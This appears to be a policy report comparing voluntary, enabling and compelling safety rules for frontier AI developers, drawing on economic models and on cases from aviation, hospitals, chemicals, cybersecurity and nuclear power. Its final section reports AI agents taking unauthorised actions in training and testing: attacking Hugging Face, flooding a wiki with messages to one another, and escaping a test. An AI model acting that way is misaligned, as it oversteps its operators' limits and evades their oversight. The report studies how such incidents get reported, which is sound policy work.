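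The chance of disaster determines whether the race needs a rule. In the model, if skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers are better off as a group taking the risk when the chance of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, careful developers do better than those who skip precautions, even without a rule. Between those thresholds, developers would be better off if they were all careful, but competition pushes them to skip precautions.

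Punishing every unsafe action works well in the middle range of risk, provided the punishment is severe and easy to impose. But it also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is below 33%, where Han and colleagues count risk-taking as beneficial. A regulator that knew the true risk could punish only where necessary, but nobody knows the risk early in a technology's life. By the time it becomes clear, the technology may be too widespread to control.

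Han and colleagues therefore let the two developers make a safety pledge before the race, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. A developer that refuses can skip precautions without punishment. One that pledges and then cheats is punished with a loss of speed, either by its rival, which usually loses some speed too, or by an outside institution. The researchers simulated 100 developers that tended to copy successful strategies.

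The pledges improved the results. At low risk, developers that refused to pledge did best. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers pledged, kept their pledges and punished cheats. At higher risk, careful developers did well even without a pledge. An outside institution produced similar results. Weaker punishment worked less well in the middle range, and where punishing also hurt the punisher, some developers pledged and then cheated.

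The pledge works because its supporters skip precautions if the other side refuses to sign. In the delay-or-rush game, a developer that refused would get 4 rather than 8, because its rival would rush too. A developer that signs gets 6 if it keeps the pledge and 8 minus the penalty if it breaks it. The penalty therefore still has to exceed 2, but nobody has to force a developer to sign. The White House accord of September 2026 is also optional but has no penalty, so in the model it would achieve little more than permission to talk.

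This result applies poorly to frontier AI because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by what the racers receive. In their model, a reckless developer that causes a disaster loses its own winnings but harms nobody else. By that measure, a 30% chance of disaster can be worth taking. If the model included harm to the public, the range in which developers could safely refuse to pledge would be much smaller, and might disappear. The case for letting them refuse is therefore strongest for practices whose failure mainly hurts the developer.

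Han and colleagues also note that a vaccine maker can't collect its prize until the authorities are satisfied that the product is safe, whereas an AI developer can usually release its model and start earning without such approval. Under a licensing system, the first AI developer to finish would likewise earn nothing from the public until regulators approved its model, which would remove most of the reward for rushing.

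### Volunteering to avoid a law

A developer may also accept a burden because it expects something worse if it refuses. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled a regulator and a polluting company negotiating over how much the company would clean up. The company might agree in return for a subsidy, or because it feared regulation.

Without a subsidy, the company will voluntarily spend no more than the cost of a mandate multiplied by the probability that it passes. If a law would cost it $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing, it will spend up to $30 million on voluntary measures to avoid the law. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) derives this limit in a similar model.

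That limit can pay for a more than proportional share of the safety effort, because the last improvements are often the most expensive. If the cost rises with the square of the effort, $30 million pays for about 55% of the effort the law would have required. The regulator may well prefer getting 55% for certain to a 30% chance of getting all of it, especially since it also avoids the work of getting a law passed.

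The company won't necessarily pay that much. *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1998) explains that the agreement could be stronger or weaker than a mandate, depending on how likely regulation is, who has more bargaining power and how costly subsidies are for the government. An earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), found that the agreement is generally stronger when a law is more likely.

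Voluntary agreements are attractive when the company knows more than the regulator. Segerson considers farms that pollute a shared body of water. The government sets a target for water quality and gives farmers time and partial subsidies to meet it before imposing mandatory controls. She shows that if the threat of controls is credible, the farmers choose the cheapest methods, even though the government doesn't know which methods suit each farm. She stresses that the threat is credible only if the regulator is prepared to carry it out. Frontier developers also know far more about their models than any agency does, but nobody can test whether a model is safe as well as a government can test whether water is clean.

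Companies may act early to keep a law off the agenda. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; *Journal of Law and Economics*, 2000) models an industry whose customers want stricter pollution rules but must bear the cost of organising before they can lobby for them. The companies clean up just enough to make organising not worth the cost. If organising is very expensive, they do nothing because they face no threat of lobbying. They may also do nothing if it is very cheap, because preventing lobbying would require too much cleaning up. US data on toxic chemicals gave the theory some support, since releases were lower in states with more members of conservation groups.

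Under certain conditions, both sides gain when companies head off a law by adopting voluntary measures. Maxwell and colleagues measure this gain against the law that lobbying would have produced, after subtracting what each side would have spent on lobbying. In their model, that law is weaker than the ideal one, and the voluntary measures can be even further from the ideal. They also find that companies can head off laws in more situations when they coordinate, which they see as a reason to let competitors agree on voluntary standards. This reasoning supports an enabling rule, but only where companies face the threat of a compelling one.

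Early voluntary action can weaken that threat. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator has to work to get a law passed, and it has less to gain from the law once the company has done part of the job. Suppose the company in the earlier example first spends $5 million voluntarily, and the regulator then makes less effort, so the chance of a law falls from 30% to 15%. The most the company would now accept in total is 15% of $100 million plus 85% of the $5 million, or $19.25 million, which is almost $11 million less than before.

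Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that such early action makes society worse off if the regulator then negotiates a voluntary agreement, but better off if the regulator can only legislate. They acknowledge that an earlier model with a different order of events gave the opposite result for voluntary agreements. The political effect seems realistic. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules.

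A stronger threat doesn't always produce more voluntary effort. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models an industry that can prevent a campaign for a law only by doing enough to satisfy an activist group. The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented case where the law would cost the industry $100 million and a campaign would cost the activists a tenth of what the law is worth to them.

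| Chance that a proposed law passes | Voluntary effort that would satisfy the activists, as a share of the law's requirements | Cost of that effort | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33% | $11 million | $15 million | Volunteers |
| 50% | 80% | $64 million | $50 million | Waits |
| 80% | 88% | $77 million | $80 million | Volunteers |

When the law has a 15% chance of passing, the activists settle for little, and the industry volunteers because it can satisfy them cheaply. At 50%, they demand most of what the law would require, and the industry would rather take the chance that the law fails. At 80%, the law is so likely that the industry volunteers again, which saves it a little because it does slightly less than the law would demand. Raising the threat from 15% to 50% therefore ends voluntary action in this example. In Segerson and Miceli's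 model, by contrast, a higher probability helps because the company bargains directly with the regulator, and their agreement settles the matter.

When several companies could avert a law by acting voluntarily, each would prefer that the others make the effort. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that part of an industry would still volunteer while the rest benefited without contributing. The industry as a whole would prefer this arrangement to an emissions tax, although it isn't the cheapest way to cut pollution.

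A company may also hold back from voluntary action because it fears showing how much it can do. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) points out that if voluntary action fails to prevent a law, regulators may demand more from the companies that have already shown they can comply. A frontier developer that lets outside experts read its unredacted risk reports might worry that officials will expect the same access permanently.

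These models imply that a government that promises never to compel frontier AI developers removes one of their main reasons to adopt safety practices voluntarily, unless it offers rewards instead. A federal law that displaced state safety laws without replacing their duties would have a similar effect, because it would make a costly mandate less likely. A developer that expects the AI race to be over before Congress acts also has little reason to adopt safety practices now to avoid a law.

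### Reporting one's own failures

After something has gone wrong, developers also choose whether to report it or hope that nobody finds out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show when a violator will report itself. Suppose a regulator examines one company in five, catches every violation at the companies it examines, and fines violators $1 million. A company that keeps quiet would pay $200,000 on average, so it will report itself if the fine for reporting is no higher. In general, for violators to report themselves, the fine for reporting can be at most the chance of detection multiplied by the fine for concealment.

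At $200,000, a violation costs the company as much on average as it did before, so the discount doesn't encourage more violations. But the regulator has less work. If 40 out of 100 companies break the rule and report it, the regulator can examine 12 of the remaining 60 instead of 20 of all 100. An early report can also make it easier to limit the damage, as with a toxic spill.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why companies often don't report their own violations. They thought the discount for reporting was often too small. Some companies underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, and others know that the regulator is unlikely to detect their particular violation. Some don't realise that they have broken a rule. A developer running thousands of AI agents could easily be unaware of what some of them have done.

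Kaplow and Shavell's model includes fines but no other loss from disclosure. For a frontier developer, lost customers or a fall in its share price may matter much more than the fine. The following illustrative extension, which is not part of their model, adds these losses.

Let L be the loss from disclosure, which the developer suffers whether it reports the incident or the regulator discovers it. Let q be the chance of detection and S the fine for concealment, and suppose that reporting carries no fine. Reporting then costs L. Silence costs q(S + L) on average. The developer reports only if L is no more than q(S + L), which simplifies to:

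L ≤ qS / (1 − q)

With a 20% chance of detection and a $1 million fine, the limit is $250,000. A developer that would lose $300,000 in business from disclosure stays silent, even though reporting carries no fine. Changing the rules moves the limit as follows.

| Rule | Largest loss at which the developer still reports |
|---|---|
| 20% detection, $1 million fine, no confidentiality | $250,000 |
| Detection rises to 50% | $1 million |
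| Fine rises to $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Confidentiality halves the loss from reporting | About $667,000 |
| Confidentiality cuts the loss from reporting by 75% | $4 million |

Each row after the first changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. The limit rises in proportion to the fine, but more than proportionally with the chance of detection. Confidentiality has an especially large effect as the loss from reporting falls towards the expected loss from exposure. If confidentiality cuts the loss from reporting by 80% or more, the developer always reports, because a certain loss of one-fifth of L is no worse than a 20% chance of losing all of L.

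A large developer's disclosure loss could be much bigger than the amounts in the table. If it were $100 million, a $1 million fine would produce a report only if the chance of detection were above 99%. At 20% detection, the fine would have to be $400 million. For incidents that could badly damage a developer's reputation, a secure confidential channel may therefore do more to encourage reporting than any politically realistic increase in fines. Developers might also fear that being caught in a cover-up would be worse than the original failure. If discovery by the regulator tripled the disclosure loss, the limit in the basic case would double to $500,000.

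Near misses are the hardest case, because an event that hurt nobody may leave no trace outside the company. If the chance of detection is 1%, a $1 million fine gives the company reason to report only when disclosure would cost about $10,000 or less. Without a fine, confidentiality would have to remove 99% of the loss from disclosure to make reporting worthwhile. The two work better together. With the $1 million fine, a confidential channel that removed 95% of the loss would make reporting worthwhile when disclosure would otherwise cost up to $250,000. The government could also improve detection by protecting whistleblowers or placing evaluators inside the company.

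The drawback of letting a developer report without paying anything is that it escapes the fine for the violation itself. But if the regulator charged the $200,000 that Kaplow and Shavell's model allows, the limit on L would fall to zero, and any developer with something to lose from disclosure would stay silent. A regulator that mainly wants to learn from failures should therefore charge little or nothing for a report. One that charges more to hold developers accountable will receive fewer reports unless it can also improve detection or raise the fine for concealment.

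### Few developers, uncertain harms and foreign rivals

In Han and colleagues' simulations, developers learn by watching many others succeed or fail. There are few real frontier developers, and they may not get many races to learn from. Their small number does make monitoring easier, because a regulator could examine every company instead of a sample and so depend less on self-reports. Kaplow and Shavell observe that self-reporting saves little when officers are already watching for violations, as traffic police do. Evaluators working inside each developer would be in a similar position, although a prompt report could still help them limit the damage from a violation.

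But when there are few developers, each refusal also matters more. If one factory stays out of an agreement to cut pollution, the other factories' cuts still reduce pollution, whereas one developer that stays out of a pacing agreement can undo it. Han and colleagues expect their main findings to hold with more than two developers, but they left commitments among larger groups to future work.

The harm a real model might cause is uncertain, so nobody can fill in the delay-or-rush table with much confidence, and two developers may fill it in differently. One that thinks a catastrophe is likely may want to delay regardless of what its rival does, while a more optimistic rival may think the race is worth winning.

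The possible size of the harm also limits what fines can do. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the largest possible fine, which might equal everything the violator owns, is at least as large as the harm, but the harm from an AI catastrophe could far exceed a developer's wealth. They make this assumption to exclude cases in which the best policy is to examine everyone, so dropping it could strengthen the argument for examining every frontier model. The possibility of harm beyond a developer's wealth also favours penalties for skipping a precaution over penalties that apply only after a disaster.

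Foreign rivals are a problem because domestic law may not reach them. In the original table, suppose the United States imposes an expected penalty of 3 for rushing, while a foreign rival faces none and rushes. The American developer now gets 2 by delaying and 1 by rushing, so it delays. Its rival gets 8, whereas each company would have received 4 without the law. If the foreign model is just as dangerous, the law has changed one company's behaviour without removing the danger. This objection to domestic law is much weaker if the foreign rival is too far behind to take advantage of the delay.

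Antitrust relief has the same limitation, since it can't make a foreign company join a pacing agreement or keep to one. Han and colleagues give the European Union and the United Nations as examples of institutions that might punish broken pledges, but neither has authority over every frontier developer. Foreign competition both strengthens and weakens the threat of regulation. A domestic mandate would hurt American developers more if they have foreign rivals, so they would concede more to avoid one. But legislators would also be more reluctant to pass the mandate, and if developers know this, they may offer very little.

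## What happened when other dangerous industries tried each kind of rule?

Airlines, hospitals, chemical companies, nuclear plants and businesses exposed to cyberattacks have worked under voluntary safety schemes, some of them for decades. Governments usually had compelling rules in force at the same time, so these cases are better evidence of how the two kinds of rule combine than of how either works alone.

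### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

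The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to pay for a national reporting system but asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised pilots would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Anyone who works in aviation can send a report, and NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter before sharing the lessons.

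The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, as CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* notes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days can usually still avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may record the violation. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

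Operators must report accidents separately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. A pilot therefore has no choice about disclosing a crash, but has a personal reason to disclose a near miss that the authorities might otherwise never discover.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million in total. Analysts have sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could correct a hazard. They read many reports for each alert they send. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. NASA says the reports also contributed considerably to a binding rule, the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which forbids airline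 crews from doing anything inessential during critical stages of a flight.

The main weakness of the data is that nobody knows what share of incidents pilots report. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns against statistical claims that rest only on the number of reports. Monthly reports have grown more than twentyfold, but that may be because people have become more willing to report or because there are more flights. NASA also concedes that nobody can count the accidents the system prevented. There is therefore strong evidence that confidentiality and limited immunity bring in reports, but weaker evidence of how much safer they have made flying.

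### Why hospitals miss much of the harm

US hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, must track medical errors and injuries to patients. Reviewers for the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) identified cases of harm in a national sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, then checked whether the hospitals' own reporting systems contained them. HHS OIG's 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that the systems had captured 14% of the cases.

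Fear of punishment may not have been the main reason events went unreported. According to hospital administrators, 61% of all harmful events were ones that staff did not think of as reportable, and another 25% were ones that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Confidentiality might have helped with some of the second group, but it doesn't help a nurse who doesn't realise that an event is reportable. The inspector general recommended a common list of reportable events.

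HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals still missed half of the harm events, often because they defined harm narrowly. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one also counts harm found in ways other than incident reports. Hospitals seem to have found most of the events they caught by looking for harm instead of waiting for someone to report it. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of those events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The inspector general had enough information on 48 of the events hospitals caught, and hospitals had investigated only 17 of them.

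Some events must also go to state or federal authorities. The companion report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, allows a rough comparison of mandatory and voluntary reporting in the same hospitals:

| Harm events that hospitals had caught | Number | Reported outside the hospital | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside report required | 15 | 5 | 33% |
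| Outside report voluntary | 79 | 7 | 9% |

The legal duty seems to have helped, though 15 is a very small sample and hospitals may have been more likely to report the events it covers anyway. Hospitals still ignored the duty twice as often as they obeyed it. Because they had also missed half of the harm, only about 6% of the harm was reported to anyone outside the hospitals.

In its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, the US Institute of Medicine recommended splitting incident reporting in two. Hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries, while a confidential, voluntary system would collect lesser errors and near misses. The argument for making the first kind mandatory is that the public is owed an account of serious harm, and that a regulator has some chance of catching a hospital that conceals it, because serious harm leaves evidence such as an injured patient or an angry family.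 Near misses are much more common, and fines alone rarely bring them to light, for the reasons given with the self-reporting model in the previous section. Aviation already divides its reports in roughly this way.

This argument assumes that serious harm is easy to see, but in the 2025 review, hospitals were no more likely to catch severe harm than temporary harm. Even if staff must report serious incidents, many will therefore go unreported unless staff know exactly which incidents count and somebody checks the underlying records.

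### Cybersecurity, from permission to duty

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a clear example of an enabling rule. A company that noticed an attack might hesitate to warn others, because a customer could sue it for passing on personal data or a competition authority could object to talks between rivals. The law doesn't require companies to share anything, but it removed these risks for those that share "cyber threat indicators", the technical signs of an attack, or defensive measures against one. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), it exempts them from antitrust liability, protects the information from freedom-of-information requests, preserves trade secrets and limits what federal agencies may do with the information.

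Organisations shared more cyber threat information over the next ten years, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The law firm says the act strengthened the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telecommunications networks. Its account is weak evidence that the act caused the increase, because sharing might have grown anyway as attacks became more frequent, and because Wiley Rein advises companies that benefit from the act's protections.

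The government's channel for companies and agencies to exchange indicators automatically was a clear disappointment. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that its use had fallen sharply. An important federal contributor had stopped supplying data because of security concerns, and the agency in charge had no strategy for recruiting and keeping other contributors. The liability protection could not solve either problem, because neither was a legal risk to companies. Companies can also share through private groups, so the fall in federal traffic doesn't prove that they were sharing less overall.

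Congress then let the law expire on 30 September 2025. It restored the protections six weeks later, let them lapse again at the end of January, and renewed them retroactively on 3 February 2026. Computer Weekly reported that the 2025 lapse appeared to have had little effect on sharing. The protections may have mattered less than their supporters had claimed. But companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law, and six weeks is too short to tell.

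The uncertainty has continued. The law now runs only until 11 December 2026, although a defence bill the House has passed would extend it to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Industry groups warn that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A company deciding whether to build a permanent sharing system needs to know that the legal protection will last.

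Companies can share the signs of an attack fairly painlessly, because the information is mostly about the attacker, but admitting to a breach is harder. After the attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline, Congress decided that voluntary cooperation did not give the government enough information. In 2022 it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes.

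Companies do not yet have to meet those deadlines. The federal cybersecurity agency proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and estimated that they would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. It missed its legal deadline and then a September 2026 target, and sent the final version for White House review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The rule should take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress acted, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. The enabling law of 2015 needed no comparable definitions of who was covered and what counted as an incident, because participation was voluntary. A reporting law for a handful of frontier developers should be easier to write than the cybersecurity rule, but legislators would still have to define which incidents developers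 must report.

### The chemical industry's promises

A poisonous gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

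The programme required very little that an outsider could measure. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how large. Companies set their own targets, assessed their own progress once a year and had the chief executive sign the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements, partly because antitrust rules often limit how competitors may punish each other.

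*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members nevertheless became cleaner. It followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size making similar products. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members at any time, and these owned about a third of the plants.

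Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that companies joined for protection. Membership made careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders, so a careless one could gain a better reputation without becoming more careful.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during those years, so this test relied on few cases. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly 50% over the period. Improvement sped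 up after 1990, but only among non-members, perhaps because the programme turned public attention towards them.

Responsible Care later became stricter. The trade association told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. If so, a mandatory disclosure law helped to improve a voluntary scheme, since the research would have been impossible without the emissions data that the law made public.

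### Which volunteers follow through

Companies may volunteer to regulate themselves in order to avoid a law. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether companies follow through on such commitments. They looked at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to regulate themselves. Those facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

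This complicates the case for using threats. A threat may persuade a company to make a promise, but a company that promises only to escape punishment has little reason to keep its word once the threat has passed. Routine inspection, by contrast, continues after the promise. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. The facilities they observed differed in many ways, so some of the pattern may reflect which companies volunteer and when. If the pattern carries over to AI, the White House accord of September 2026 is in a weak position, since the companies signed it under heavy political pressure and no regulator inspects them regularly.

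Because volunteers differ from everyone else, one popular American programme is also very hard to judge. Since 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has run the Voluntary Protection Programs. Employers with good safety systems can apply, and OSHA takes those it accepts off its list for routine inspections. In this report's terms, this is a conditional benefit. OSHA has long advertised that the average member's rate of serious injuries is 52% below its industry's average.

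That figure is weak evidence of the programme's effect, because a workplace generally needs a below-average injury rate to qualify for the highest tier. If half the factories in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have six, the average is four. If OSHA admits only factories below the average, members will already have an injury rate 50% lower than the industry's when they join. Members also have a reason not to record injuries that could get them removed from the programme. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that OSHA had not properly assessed whether the programme worked and had let some workplaces stay in it that no longer met the requirements.

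The evidence for compulsory inspection is better. In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson examined workplaces that California's workplace regulator had chosen at random for inspection, so these workplaces were no safer or more cooperative than others to begin with. Injuries fell by 9.4% at inspected workplaces compared with similar uninspected ones, with no detectable loss of jobs.

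### The regulator behind the nuclear industry

The most admired case of self-regulation is in American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and shows chief executives how their plants compare. It doesn't publish the grades, which makes it easier for staff to speak frankly to inspectors. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, concluded that INPO was highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

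INPO could rely on others to punish a plant that ignored it. Rees called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice passed its assessments to the commission, which followed up with its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer adds financial pressure by requiring its members to belong to INPO and considering their INPO grades when setting premiums. Participation was nominally voluntary, but refusing would have been very costly for a utility.

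The utilities also had unusual reasons to cooperate. There were few of them, an accident at any plant could turn the public against them all, and regulation protected them from much of the competition other businesses face. A utility could spend more on safety, or tell another how to avoid a fault, without losing customers. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the commission was also tightening its own requirements after Three Mile Island.

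### What the better schemes had that frontier AI lacks

Looking back over such programmes, King argues that the effective ones rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. They also tend to have impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum where members can revise the rules. INPO fits this description well, unlike Responsible Care before its reforms.

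Aviation reporting depends on a compelling rule as much as INPO does, though less obviously, because pilots face no penalty for not reporting to NASA. The limited immunity they get for reporting is valuable only because the FAA can suspend their licences for mistakes.

RAND, a research organisation, has applied lessons from other industries to security at AI developers. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American programmes that enforce security standards, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They rated four possible arrangements for AI. The second column matches each arrangement to the kinds of rule used in this report.

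| Arrangement | Kind of rule | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces | Compelling | High | High | High |
| Authorisation needed to sell to federal agencies | Conditional benefit | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Voluntary, with outside audits | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Voluntary and enabling | Low | Low | Low |

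These ratings are informed judgements about programmes that don't yet exist, so they are weaker evidence than the emissions or hospital data. Mitch and colleagues also found that programmes worked less well when they lacked expert staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance or a means of enforcement. The hospital reporting duty had legal force and still failed two times in three, so the "high" in the first row is not guaranteed.

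Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and a disaster at one could bring public anger and new laws upon all of them. But frontier developers compete much more fiercely than the utilities did. Also, no federal regulator can close a frontier developer the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant, so an AI version of INPO would have no comparable regulator to turn to when a member refused to cooperate.

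The small number of frontier developers also makes confidentiality harder to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands by removing a name, a date and a flight number, but a useful description of how a group of AI agents escaped a test might identify the developer. Aviation reports also come from individual pilots, who write to NASA to protect their own licences, and the airline has little say. If an AI developer has to decide, its lawyers and investors will have views about whether to report and what to include, so a channel for individual employees would be closer to the aviation model than one for companies.

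King and Lenox could test whether the chemical industry kept its promises because factories already had to publish their emissions. They doubted that anyone could do the same in most other industries, and frontier AI has no equivalent measure that every developer must report in the same form. Even with good data, their study didn't appear until 11 years after Responsible Care began. In that time, many generations of AI models would have been released and replaced.

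## Do voluntary channels bring AI incidents to light?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which their AI agents did something unauthorised during training or testing. The count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, who thinks the true number is probably above 80. About half of the disclosed cases affected an outside organisation. The federal government issued no guidance on reporting such cases until 16 October, so for most of these disclosures, developers largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

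### What a reporting channel has to settle

Whoever sets up a reporting channel has to decide what counts as an incident. Staff in American hospitals failed to report much of the harm around them because they did not think of it as reportable, and OpenAI had a similar difficulty in 2026. It handled its agents' attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that when OpenAI's agents filled a German-language wiki with messages to one another, the company treated this as an example of misalignment, more like a research finding. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack on the day it connected the attack to its agents, but said nothing publicly about the wiki until a news agency reported it.

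Someone also has to receive the report and act on it. A victim needs a quick warning, a regulator needs a formal account, and engineers at other companies need the technical lesson. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the standards agency NIST for a workshop in May, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among many parties from formal notification of a designated authority.

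The hardest issues are confidentiality and the use of reports in court. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A developer will therefore want to know what it gets in return for reporting. Pilots who report to NASA get limited protection from punishment. A developer might accept something similar, or settle for technical help and access to other companies' reports.

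### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term) as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight their operator set. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

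An analysis in National Law Review distinguishes control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system causes the trouble, and it need not break into anything. Sending an unauthorised message to an outsider or making an unauthorised payment could be enough. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. This definition would cover the German wiki. The European Union's code of practice sets reporting deadlines only for serious security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki fitted neither category.

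The definition excludes cases where an agent obeys a malicious instruction planted by an outsider, because somebody did instruct it. TechRadar's contributor calls this a blind spot for businesses that use agents. The exclusion is sensible if the aim is to learn why agents exceed their instructions unprompted, and companies can still report the excluded cases as cyberattacks. But engineers may need some time to work out which kind of event occurred.

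The last three practices deal with reporting. The agencies ask a developer to notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if those systems were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. After making any reports the law requires, the developer should voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to the NSA and to CAISSI, NIST's AI testing centre, focusing on what the agents did without permission and why. It should also tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

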